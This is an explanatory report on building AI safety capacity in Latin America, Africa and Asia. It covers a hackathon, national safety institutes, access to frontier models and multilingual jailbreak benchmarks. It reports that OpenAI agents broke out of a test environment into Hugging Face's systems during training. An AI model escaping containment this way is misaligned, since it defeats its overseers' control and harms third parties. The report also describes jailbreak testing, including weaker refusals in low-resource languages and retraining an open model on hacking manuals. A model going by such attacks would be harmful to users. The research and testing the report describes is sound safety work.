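In June 2026, Apart Research, which organises AI safety hackathons, held one for Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical safety, security, responsible AI or governance. They submitted 216 reports, some of them from 17 physical hubs. None of the hubs was in Nigeria, Kenya or the Philippines.

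The Bogotá hub did best. Its main organiser was a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon and started only six weeks ahead, while working full-time at another job. AI agents built the website, found WhatsApp groups to advertise in and drafted the messages. Applicants had to say what problem they wanted to work on and how they would begin, which let the organiser weigh preparation as well as credentials. The hub received 179 applications for about 40 places and accepted around 60 people because it expected some to drop out. Thirty-three turned up at a large rented house, where they could work through the night and the speakers stayed on as mentors.

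Twenty-five of them submitted a report, and most had never done AI safety research. One winning team built a dataset of attacks in which Colombian armed groups used modified commercial drones, the kind of research that is easier to do from Bogotá than from Berkeley. Another team won an honourable mention for studying why models become less likely to refuse harmful requests when they act as agents.

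The table compares some of the hubs.

| Hub | Projects | Prizes and honourable mentions | Projects in the top 5% | Projects in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| São Paulo | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cape Town | 14 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| New Delhi | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bengaluru | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mérida and Guadalajara | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

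The prizes are a poor guide to quality because Apart allotted them by region, with three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Colombian teams won all three Latin American prizes, but they competed only against other Latin American teams. Two of the Colombian teams worked at the Bogotá hub and the third worked remotely from Cali. Four of the six winning teams had not worked at any hub.

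The placings are more informative, since they rank all 216 reports together. Six of Bogotá's 11 projects reached the top fifth, compared with about two for an average hub of that size. The other 16 hubs put 24 of their 118 projects there, almost exactly one in five. So gathering people in a room didn't do much by itself, and something about Bogotá made a difference. It could have been the mentors and the house, or that the organiser had nearly 180 applicants to choose from. Differences between judges could also have contributed, because hubs recruited some of them, and nearly all of Bogotá's were Colombian or lived in Colombia.

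India's two hubs together had 35 projects, more than any other country's, but only four ranked in the top fifth. ETO's figures on Indian research show a similar pattern, with many papers and relatively few influential ones. But a weekend contest is weak evidence about a country of that size, and the best Indian safety researchers may not have entered.

The surveys from Bogotá were very positive. All 16 respondents to the main one were satisfied, and 14 said they were trying to move into AI safety. But about half of the attendees did not answer it, and those who had a bad weekend were probably less likely to. The survey also recorded intentions soon after an exciting event. By comparison, only 4 percent of participants in Condor's early camps were found to be in AI safety positions, though the organiser advised treating that figure with caution. A follow-up after a year would be more informative,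 especially if it included some of the applicants the hub had turned away.

At Mexico's two hubs, a hackathon introduced beginners to AI safety research. AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* describes a less selective event, with 106 people registered and 65 attending, three of them online. None of the participants had published AI safety research before. A rehearsal on the first day showed that many expected to build a product, so the mentors spent time explaining what a research question is.

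The Mexican teams submitted 19 projects. One reached the top fifth, where an average group would have had about four, and four reached the top half, where it would have had about nine. These results are below average, but they may still be notable for such inexperienced teams, as AI Safety México says. More encouragingly, Apart chose one project, on how a middle power can protect its sovereignty over AI, to continue in its fellowship programme. The other 18 teams' progress after the weekend depends largely on whether anyone in Mérida or Guadalajara has time to keep working with them.

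### What runs short

The Bogotá organiser thinks time limits growth more than talent or money does. The hub was cheap and had far more applicants than places, but one person did all the mentoring and follow-up on nights and weekends. AI agents saved many hours before the event. They helped less afterwards, when the work was meeting participants one by one and encouraging them to continue.

BAISH has the same complaint. Sixteen volunteers each give it a few hours, and it names time and seniority as its two limits. Time is partly a matter of money, because BAISH's grants have covered day-to-day spending but can't be used for salaries. Its directors have therefore paid a part-time operations lead and some community managers out of their own donations. Funders have been more willing to pay for courses and events than for someone to help participants go from a weekend event to a year of research.

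The South has talented beginners but is short of senior researchers to mentor them. More than 1,000 people from all over the world applied for the Cape Town fellowship, including Africans who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The Bogotá hub had excellent governance mentors on site, but its strongest technical mentors joined online, and the technical teams wanted more help in person. The organiser said this was because most of Colombia's best technical safety people live abroad. The Cape Town fellows' mentors were also on other continents.

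Visiting fellowships and online mentors can make up for the lack of senior researchers for a while, and AISAR's use of computer science professors may do so for longer, but neither gives young researchers somewhere to work afterwards. BAISH's *Our Team* describes Sprejer as a full-time researcher through an AISAR scholarship and a fellowship at Apart, both temporary. BAISH's funding appeal also lists ten positions, apparently held by people connected with the group. Eight are at Northern organisations, such as Epoch and Oxford University, and two are in Latin America: a professorship at the University of Buenos Aires and the directorship of the Brazilian centre that helped to fund FAIR's paper. Some of those at Northern organisations may still work from Buenos Aires, but their employers decide what they work on.

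The shortage of permanent posts is probably the biggest constraint, because more posts would ease several of the others. A lecturer with a ten-year contract can supervise students every year, apply for grants that volunteers can't get, and finish projects that take longer than a scholarship. Students will need that supervision even more as AI agents take over routine experiments.

Creating a post doesn't guarantee that anyone suitable will take it. BAISH is raising money to pay senior staff for six months, and says that if the plan fails, it will most likely be because it couldn't find the right people. It had one person in mind. A researcher with a secure job in London would take a large risk by coming home for six months' pay, and a university that wanted to hire them would have to offer terms closer to those of the job they would be leaving.

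## Should Southern countries build their own safety institutes and AI models?

Unlike volunteers in Buenos Aires and Bogotá, a government can create permanent research posts. It could hire people to test AI models at a safety institute or to train a national model. Supporters of national models often argue that a country can't shape AI it doesn't possess.

Brazil has so far put more money into supercomputers than into testing AI. In August 2026 it announced 2.3 billion reais (several hundred million dollars) for supercomputers, according to Inversor Latam's *Brasil anunció una inversión de 2.300 millones de reales en IA* (2026). The safety institute it had promised in 2025 still had no budget.

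### What an institute needs

A safety institute needs staff, computing power, a legal mandate and access to models before release. A country without a frontier laboratory can get the first three, at least in part.

Funding the staff is the easiest part of setting up a safety institute. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that existing institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff. Even the small share of Brazil's AI plan set aside for oversight could amount to about $21 million, roughly twice that budget. Finding staff is harder because many of the Latin Americans who already do this work have jobs at Northern organisations. A new institute would probably have to hire machine-learning lecturers and security engineers and train them in safety testing.

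How much computing power an institute needs depends on which models it tests. It can pay a fee to test a closed model such as Claude on the company's machines, but it has to own or rent chips to run an open-weight model. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* warns that African groups don't have enough computing power for complex automated tests of frontier models, which are a large part of many institutes' work. Less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers are in Africa.

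India is better placed. It announced its safety institute together with more than 18,000 specialised chips for Indian AI projects, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). In Africa, a forum in Nairobi offered computing power to 130 innovators in February 2026, but they work on climate, local-language voice technology and food, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Adding a few safety testers to a scheme like that would cost little.

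A parliament can give a safety institute any legal powers over AI systems used in the country, but Indians disagree about whether theirs should have them. Participants in a consultation on India's institute agreed that it should have no regulatory powers, according to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, and some thought a clear division of roles would help it become a trusted adviser. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, who specialises in AI testing, wants a regulator that can demand tests, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, wants voluntary rules for models and binding rules only for those who use AI in areas such as hiring, credit and public services. Both spoke to Business Standard for *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026).

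India's government hasn't settled the question. On 8 October 2026, the minister responsible promised a consultation paper within a month, but his ministry has since delayed it, citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

A law allowing the government to delay AI releases would give India some influence over AI companies, because they want Indian customers. If Lesotho passed the same law, a company could choose not to offer its products there.

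### Who can see the strongest models?

Access before release is the hardest of the four to get, because it depends on companies in other countries. Even after release, companies don't offer every version to everyone. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

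Someone in Brasília could start testing Fable today, for example by asking it dangerous questions in Portuguese and recording which ones it refuses. That would show how well the safeguards work, but it would reveal much less about what the model could do for a user who bypassed them, which matters more for catastrophic risk.

It is too early to know how Anthropic will treat applications from Southern governments, but they struggled to obtain the earlier version of Mythos. In September 2026, officials from seven Latin American countries said they had difficulty getting access, according to Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). The only public authorities with access were American and European. Anthropic told two Brazilian officials who contacted it that the decision was up to its senior management. Brazil's consulate in San Francisco also raised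 the matter, without success. OpenAI's rival programme, Daybreak, was closed to them too.

Anthropic has good reason to be careful. Engineers who had used Mythos told Folha that such models find security flaws up to ten times faster, which would be just as useful to criminals. The European Union's cybersecurity agency needed more than two months to meet the company's security standards.

But denying countries access can put them in danger. Organisations with access are publishing record numbers of security updates, and attackers study each update to work out which flaw it fixes. Rodolfo Avelino, a computer scientist at Insper in São Paulo, said attackers can do this in days or even hours. A Brazilian hospital that installs updates slowly may therefore become less safe when a company in California finds a flaw and publishes the fix.

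Some dangers also appear well before a company shows its model to anyone outside. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, point out that the incident began during a training run. OpenAI needed about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure to fully understand what had happened. An institute that received the finished model a few weeks before release would have missed the incident entirely.

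### What open weights make possible

Open-weight models give outsiders much more to work with. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later, the model ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent.

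A university group in Delhi or Buenos Aires could find out how much protection this gives. It could repeat the hacking test, then train the model briefly on public hacking manuals and test it again. If the score went back up to 90 percent after a day's training, removing the material would hardly slow down a determined attacker. The group could also look inside the model for signs that it had learned the missing material from other sources. It would not need Moonshot's permission, and nobody could take away its downloaded copy if the results were embarrassing.

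The table compares what an outside tester can do with each model.

| Task | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and record the answers | Yes | Yes | If Anthropic approves |
| Test hacking skills without the strongest safeguards | Yes | No | If Anthropic approves |
| Examine the model's internal workings | Yes | No | No |
| Retrain the model and test it again | Yes | No | No |
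| Read all the training data | No | No | No |
| Watch the model during training | No | No | No |

Running a model like Kimi takes a server with several expensive chips, which most student groups don't have. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones, and a weakness in Kimi may not exist in Claude. But researchers can develop a method on Kimi and have it ready when a company gives them access to a closed model, and a group that has published good work on an open model has a much better case for getting that access.

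### Bodies that exist and bodies on paper

The international network of AI safety institutes has changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a shared focus on the science of measurement. The network has the same ten members as before, and Kenya is still the only one from Africa.

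The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first guidance document. It covers how to choose tests, how to get a model to perform at its best and how to keep results comparable. The guidance is public and meant for outside testers, so a group in São Paulo can use it even though Brazil isn't a member. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes French advice for testers who are short of time, computing power or access, which is highly relevant to a new Southern institute. The advice is to first settle which decision a test will inform, then run light tests to see whether anything deserves a closer look.

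Membership may still bring information that outsiders don't get. Canada's institute argues that testers should publish as much as possible but withhold sensitive details, such as the data used to test for biological or cyber risks. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) argues that African countries need to take part in these discussions to learn about risks that nobody would otherwise tell them about.

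Kenya joined the AI safety network at its 2024 launch in San Francisco, represented by its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya is a member even though it has no safety institute. India, which has something close to one, is not a member.

India announced its safety institute in January 2025. It planned to have a central hub distribute projects among universities and companies. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the hub as virtual. The government supports 13 safety projects, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur on "machine unlearning", which means removing the effects of harmful or incorrect training data from a model without fully retraining the model.

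In October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, a senior official, said that more projects would follow the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). This suggests that the institute had not yet been formally set up and was still only a funding programme. That would also explain why *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece published in Hindustan Times the week before, called for one and warned that if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world".

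Other Indian experts describe the same gap. Ravindran and Joshi think India's guidelines are thoughtful but that the country still lacks experts whose daily job is to inspect AI systems independently. Mayank Vatsa, a professor in Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. The 13 projects are real work, but they are research grants and don't give India a way to inspect AI systems.

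Brazil's most practical testing comes from its data protection authority, which ran a pilot with the University of São Paulo and the UN Development Programme. Over six rounds of monitoring, the university's team turned legal requirements into technical tests and applied them to AI systems used in city transport, health care and financial cybersecurity. It published the method and all seven reports.

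Three Brazilian academics discuss the pilot in Jornal GGN's *Quem testa a inteligência artificial antes que ela nos teste?* (2026) and warn that official testing isn't necessarily secure. Testers of AI agents also need isolated machines, tight control over outside connections, complete logs and a way to stop an experiment at once. OpenAI's trouble with Hugging Face shows that even a rich laboratory can get this wrong. A new institute should probably have these safeguards in place before it lets an agent try hacking tasks.

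Two bills in Brazil's Congress would give the data protection authority a leading role in regulating AI, and one would also require regular audits of high-risk systems, according to Grupo de Diarios América's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no 'existencial'* (2026). The authority, which is the country's most experienced tester, could then have legal powers that the British institute lacks. But the Brazilian debate focuses on immediate risks such as disinformation and discrimination, so the authority might never use those powers on a frontier model.

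Brazil's safety institute is still only a plan. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the government announced an institute that would focus on environmental applications. Two Brazilian think tanks, CEBRI and ITS-Rio, have proposed a broader "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute", which would give technical advice but not regulate. It has no budget or legal mandate. The government's version could do good work on deforestation without addressing catastrophic risk, so the think tanks' design looks more promising for reducing that risk.

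Africa's existing body is a university centre, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative leads with Canadian and British public money. The hub lists places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student, and plans courses in technical safety, red-teaming workshops and a curriculum for policymakers. It gives much of its attention to present harms, such as fake images of women and girls. The UCT AI Initiative also lists outcomes such as training more than 20 researchers and influencing policy in at least two African countries, though these read more like targets than results. The 20 student places may matter most, because they would noticeably enlarge Africa's small field.

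*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes a continent-wide institute, along with an early-warning system and tests in more than 25 African languages. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest starting smaller, with a working group of existing experts under the new Africa AI Council, followed by a permanent regional task force. They think this would be quicker and cheaper than waiting for each country to build its own capacity. Starting smaller also suits Africa's shortage of experienced safety researchers, since a single institute of average size might need most of them.

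### What national models are for

Chile's CENIA research centre coordinates LatamGPT, the best-known model from Latin America. It is meant to represent the region's culture and languages, including indigenous ones, better than American models do.

The team took Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and trained it further on Latin American text. Starting from an existing model instead of training one from scratch kept the cost of the first version to roughly half a million dollars. The backers included Amazon's cloud business and CAF, a regional development bank.

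The Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's safety work found no systematic safety evaluation of LatamGPT, no red-teaming results and no tests for dangerous abilities. None seems to have appeared since. Meta's tests of Llama can't replace tests of LatamGPT, because further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

LatamGPT is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, since anyone who wanted help with an attack could download a stronger model. The missing tests matter more for the schools and ministries that might use it. They are also a missed opportunity, because the project has brought together the kind of engineers a Latin American safety institute would need.

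The South African company Lelapa AI released a much smaller model, InkubaLM, in 2024. It has 0.4 billion parameters and covers five African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiZulu. Lelapa trained it from scratch, so African engineers made every choice about its data and design, whereas LatamGPT's team inherited most of those choices from Meta. But a model this small can't do much of what makes frontier models worrying, so researchers can learn little about frontier models by testing it.

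India has gone furthest. Its government shortlisted 12 teams to build Indian models, and companies such as Sarvam AI launched theirs at a summit in 2026. Some of these models beat frontier models on regional tests, especially at understanding documents, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. In November 2026 the government launched another family of models, Chariot-1 (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

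Southern countries want their own AI models mostly for economic and cultural reasons. Kenya, for example, wants to go from consuming AI to being a net exporter of home-grown AI products by 2030, according to Thiga's *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (2026). These aims are reasonable, but a model that meets them may do nothing about catastrophic risk.

### Can a country shape what it doesn't possess?

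The best evidence for the claim comes from diplomacy. When China's president visited Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China, which have the strongest AI models, agreed without other countries to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava responded that India and other countries must have a part in such talks.

But having a smaller model doesn't seem to bring the same influence. Chile leads LatamGPT and has signed Pax Silica, an American initiative on chips, AI and critical minerals whose members were supposed to get priority access to American technology. By September 2026, the Chilean government still couldn't use Mythos. The European Union's cybersecurity agency could. The agency owns no frontier model, but the EU is a huge market with its own AI law and close ties to Washington. Kenya got its seat in the network without an institute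 or a well-known model. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that market size and alliances matter more than a modest national model.

A frontier model might bring bargaining power, but few Southern countries could pay for one. Training one costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer soon needs a better one. India's whole AI mission has a budget of about $1.25 billion, which also has to cover chips, courses and start-ups.

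A Southern country that did succeed would add another competitor to the race, which could increase the risk of misuse. Moonshot, for example, took real steps to limit misuse but still published a model far better at hacking than its previous one. Each extra company or government that had to agree would also make the kind of pause Christiano wants harder to arrange.

The case for building smaller models is stronger. A ministry that can fall back on one is less vulnerable if an American company raises its prices or the US government restricts exports. Downloading an open-weight Chinese model such as Kimi would provide much of that security more cheaply, although a local model may handle local languages better and wouldn't depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights.

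Engineers also learn things from training a model that they can't learn from using one, such as how the choice of training text changes its behaviour. A safety institute needs some people with that experience to question what companies tell it. A project the size of InkubaLM or LatamGPT can provide that experience without bringing the country closer to the frontier.

Independent checks, though, depend more on skill and access than on owning the models. The Buenos Aires group that studied AI debate used Anthropic's models free of charge, without needing an Argentine rival to Claude, and learned something useful about how people judge them.

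For a government that cares about catastrophic risk, the first $10 million would therefore probably do more good in an institute than in a model. Governments will keep funding models for other reasons, and they can attach conditions to the money. Chile and its partners could require published safety tests before each new version of LatamGPT. Brazil could reserve 1 percent of the time on its new supercomputers for safety researchers, which would probably give them more computing power than any Latin American safety group has ever had. One of the two projects involves the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek, so American companies might hesitate to let anyone test their models there, but researchers could test open-weight models without anyone's approval.

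## Can safety tests designed in the North be adapted elsewhere?

A safety researcher who got time on one of Brazil's new supercomputers would need tests to run. Many good ones are free to download, but most of them test models in English.

A safety benchmark is a fixed list of requests with a rule for scoring a model's answers. JailbreakBench, which is widely used, has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud, malware and harassment, and 100 harmless requests. A tester sends every request to a model and records whether the model helped or refused. The main score is the share of harmful requests that the model refused. Testers use the harmless requests to detect models that refuse too much, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

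People can label a few hundred answers, but a large benchmark produces hundreds of thousands, so testers usually have another AI model judge the answers and compare a sample of its labels with human labels. In a language with little online text for models to learn from, the tested model may misunderstand the request and the judge may misunderstand the answer.

### What translation leaves out

Speakers of some African languages describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase that literally means "thrown away water", according to Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who spoke at an event reported in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A health chatbot that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency. Translating an English test wouldn't reveal this problem, because a translator working from "my waters have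 broken" might never produce the phrase patients use.

Insults can lose their meaning in translation. American racists use watermelon in a slur against Black people, but the slur means nothing in Portuguese. A model that answers a translated prompt containing the slur hasn't failed a safety test, because the prompt is no longer hateful. Brazilian hate speech also has targets and stereotypes that an American list of test prompts leaves out.

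Many people also mix languages. A student in Ibadan may begin a sentence in Yoruba and finish it in English, while a translated benchmark contains only formal Yoruba.

### Whom does a model protect?

Brito, Rios and colleagues at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil tried to avoid these problems in *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026). Their benchmark, MiJaBench (short for Minority Jailbreaking Benchmark), tests whether models refuse to write hate speech about different minorities. A jailbreak is a request worded to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

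The team started with hateful statements from separate English and Portuguese collections, so it didn't have to translate any. It took 2,000 statements about each of 13 groups in English and each of nine groups in Portuguese. The Portuguese set includes immigrants and the elderly, who are missing from the English one. An AI model then turned each statement into a request for hateful text, placed in one of 21 kinds of setting, such as history or sport. After discarding 39 faulty requests, the team had 43,961 left.

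It sent all of them to 14 models. Twelve were open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. The others were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. That produced 615,454 answers, which three AI judges labelled safe or harmful by majority vote. The vote matched human labels for 90.5 percent of a sample of 2,112 answers, and the judges did almost as well in Portuguese as in English.

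Models protected some groups far better than others, a pattern Brito and colleagues call the "Selective Safety Trap". Within a single model, the rate of safe answers varied by up to 42 percent between groups.

The largest Qwen model tested gave safe answers to 16 percent of the English requests overall. The rate was 31 percent for requests about Black people (about 620 of 2,000) and 7 percent for those about people with mental disabilities (about 140 of 2,000). A tester who reported only the average would miss this more than fourfold difference.

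The difference between groups was smaller in Portuguese. Averaged over the models, the rate in English was 12.29 points above the mean for Black people and 8.05 points below it for disabled people, a gap of about 20 points. In Portuguese, the rates were 4.91 points above and 4.07 below, a gap of about nine. So a Brazilian team building a test for Brazil found a bigger fault in English, the kind of result sought in *antropofagia*.

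Brito and colleagues think that models have learned to refuse the kinds of hatred that Americans argue about most, without learning what makes hatred harmful in general. Their evidence is that models protected Mexicans much better than Chinese people, though both are common targets of xenophobia. This is plausible, but the hateful statements differed between groups. One of the English ones says only that Asians are usually short. Models may have refused less often for some groups because the statements about them were milder.

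They also conclude that safety varies more between groups in larger models. The smallest Qwen model gave safe answers to only 2 percent of requests, so its rates could hardly differ between groups. The larger Qwen model gave safe answers at least a little more often for every group, and much more often for some. Size doesn't seem to fully explain how often a model answers safely, since a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters did so 36 percent of the time, more than twice as often as the large Qwen.

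The team then tried to fix that small Llama model by training it on pairs of good and bad answers. They left out every example about Native Americans, yet safe answers about this group rose from 32 to 73 percent, so the training apparently carried over to a group it didn't cover. But MiJaBench has no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model also started refusing ordinary questions about Native American history. None of the 14 models is close to today's best, so repeating the test on current ones would be a good project for a student group.

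### Do safeguards still weaken in other languages?

According to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's safeguards often failed when harmful requests were in languages with little training data, and Deng and colleagues found that same year that models were more likely to give harmful answers in such languages.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated Deng and colleagues' test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference between well-resourced and less-resourced languages was within one percent. But the less-resourced languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which each have tens of millions of speakers. *LSR* (2026) tested four West African languages and found that the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in those languages.

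These results can both be true, because one test counted harmful answers and the other counted refusals. Some answers are neither. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) added a third label for answers that miss the point of the request, usually because the model hasn't understood it. They tested 16 models in English and several African languages, and the table gives some of the results.

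| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages | Off-target answers, English | Off-target answers, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
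| Average of all 16 | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, refusals fell from 78.1 percent in English to 62.7 percent in the African languages, but harmful answers barely rose. Off-target answers replaced most of the missing refusals. A low refusal rate like the ones in *LSR* therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is giving harmful answers.

Off-target answers aren't a sign of safety. A tester who counted every answer that wasn't harmful as safe would rate Gemini 3.1 Pro almost 98 percent safe in African languages, although it refused only 54 percent of the requests. If a later version understood more, some of the off-target answers could become harmful. This seems to have happened with Grok in Amharic. On one set of requests, off-target answers fell from about 50 percent in Grok 3 to 27 percent in Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13 to 18 percent.

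The gap has narrowed, but mainly for the strongest models and the better-resourced languages. The difference in harmful answers between English and the African languages halved, from 7 points with GPT-4o to 3.5 with GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.8 gave fewer harmful answers in the African languages than in English, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, gave more than twice as many. On JailbreakBench's requests, Haiku's rate was 2 percent in English, 11 percent in Swahili and 58 percent in Yoruba. A clinic or school with little money is most likely to use a cheap model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these figures may be out of date.

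Small differences in the table, such as the 1.4 points between English and the African average, also mean little because the AI judge was often wrong. Three native speakers of each language labelled a sample of 1,500 answers. Some disagreement is normal with three labels to choose from, but the judge agreed with the speakers' majority only 65 percent of the time. Agreement was 80 percent in Swahili but 57 percent in Amharic, which has its own script. Two newer judges did slightly better, at just under 70 percent.

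Local content mattered as much as language. Akinode and colleagues had native speakers rework JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests to include African places and institutions, such as a national school exam. Even in English, the share of harmful answers rose from 1 to 7 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 2 to 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The reworked requests were also more detailed than the originals, so the local setting may not explain the whole increase. Still, a British tester who used only the original list would have missed these failures in English.

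The team also collected 343 new requests from writers in Nigeria, on topics such as local government and regional conflicts. Models gave harmful answers to these fairly often too, but the team had removed requests that GPT-5.2 refused easily, so the set is harder than an ordinary sample. When the team mixed English into the African-language versions, models gave fewer off-target answers. Harmful answers rose for some models and languages and fell for others.

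*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) looked inside models to find out why they fail to refuse harmful requests in less-resourced languages. The models still had an internal signal that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but it was weaker in these languages and often didn't lead to a refusal. When the researchers strengthened that signal in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, refusals recovered. If larger models work the same way, developers may be able to improve safety in Hausa without collecting huge amounts of Hausa text.

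### Testing the system that people use

All these benchmarks test a model on its own. A hospital or ministry uses a model as part of a larger system, with its own data, staff and power supply, and somebody has to check that system as well.

Outside experts rarely audit AI systems in the South. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments over the past decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia together. They found no published full audit of a system in use in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Other researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Britain, by comparison, has 524 companies that offer to check AI systems.

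Their audit of the model that scored 3.9 million children shows how a good test result can mislead. The model predicted which children the authorities would separate from their families, which happens to about three in 1,000. Its main test score, which measures how well it ranks children from low to high risk, was 0.94 out of 1. That score is high partly because the model correctly ranks a huge number of low-risk children. At the risk level that triggered an alert, the model missed 27 percent of the children who were later separated. If three in 1,000 of the 3.9 million were separated, it would miss about 3,200 children. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, though its developers had left them out of both training and testing.

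Local checks can also find problems that are easy to fix. Galdon Clavell and Magaard audited Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse, and found that it tended to underestimate the danger for women aged 18 to 39. Hospitals can warn staff about this immediately. In 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found something to improve in every system.

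### A case for African tests of severe risk

Almost all of this concerns everyday harm, but Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to disasters in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of them work in Africa, several at the ILINA Program in Kenya. They argue that a model can pass every test in London and still contribute to a disaster in a country where the power fails and hospitals are short of staff, which they call the portability gap.

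Ireri and colleagues compare AI testing to the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere and worked in many regions. It failed in much of Africa, where money went to eradication while health services were too weak to treat existing cases. Malaria was the same hazard everywhere, but people in Africa were more vulnerable and more exposed to it. Ireri and colleagues want AI testers to examine the hazard, people's vulnerability to it and their exposure to it.

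Their main example is health care. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary. An overworked nurse has little time to question a wrong answer from an AI tool, and mistakes in one weak system can spread to others that depend on it.

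A disaster could also begin with someone using AI to write propaganda that exploits a local ethnic dispute, which radio and text messages could then carry to people who have never used the internet. An AI-designed toxin would do more damage where health services are already struggling. And a person supervising an AI agent can't stop it if their internet connection fails.

#### How bad is severe?

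Ireri and colleagues call a risk severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people within months, cause hundreds of casualties within weeks, or cause losses equal to 5 percent of a country's GDP. They count only sudden harm that would not have happened without frontier AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI use a similar threshold for deaths, but their economic threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 percent of Britain's annual output and more than 150 percent of Kenya's. Britain could borrow and recover, while Kenya would probably face a currency collapse and need decades of international support. Under the rule of 5 percent of annual output, the threshold would be $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $180 billion for Britain. The rule changes little for rich countries because Britain's threshold would be close to what the companies already use.

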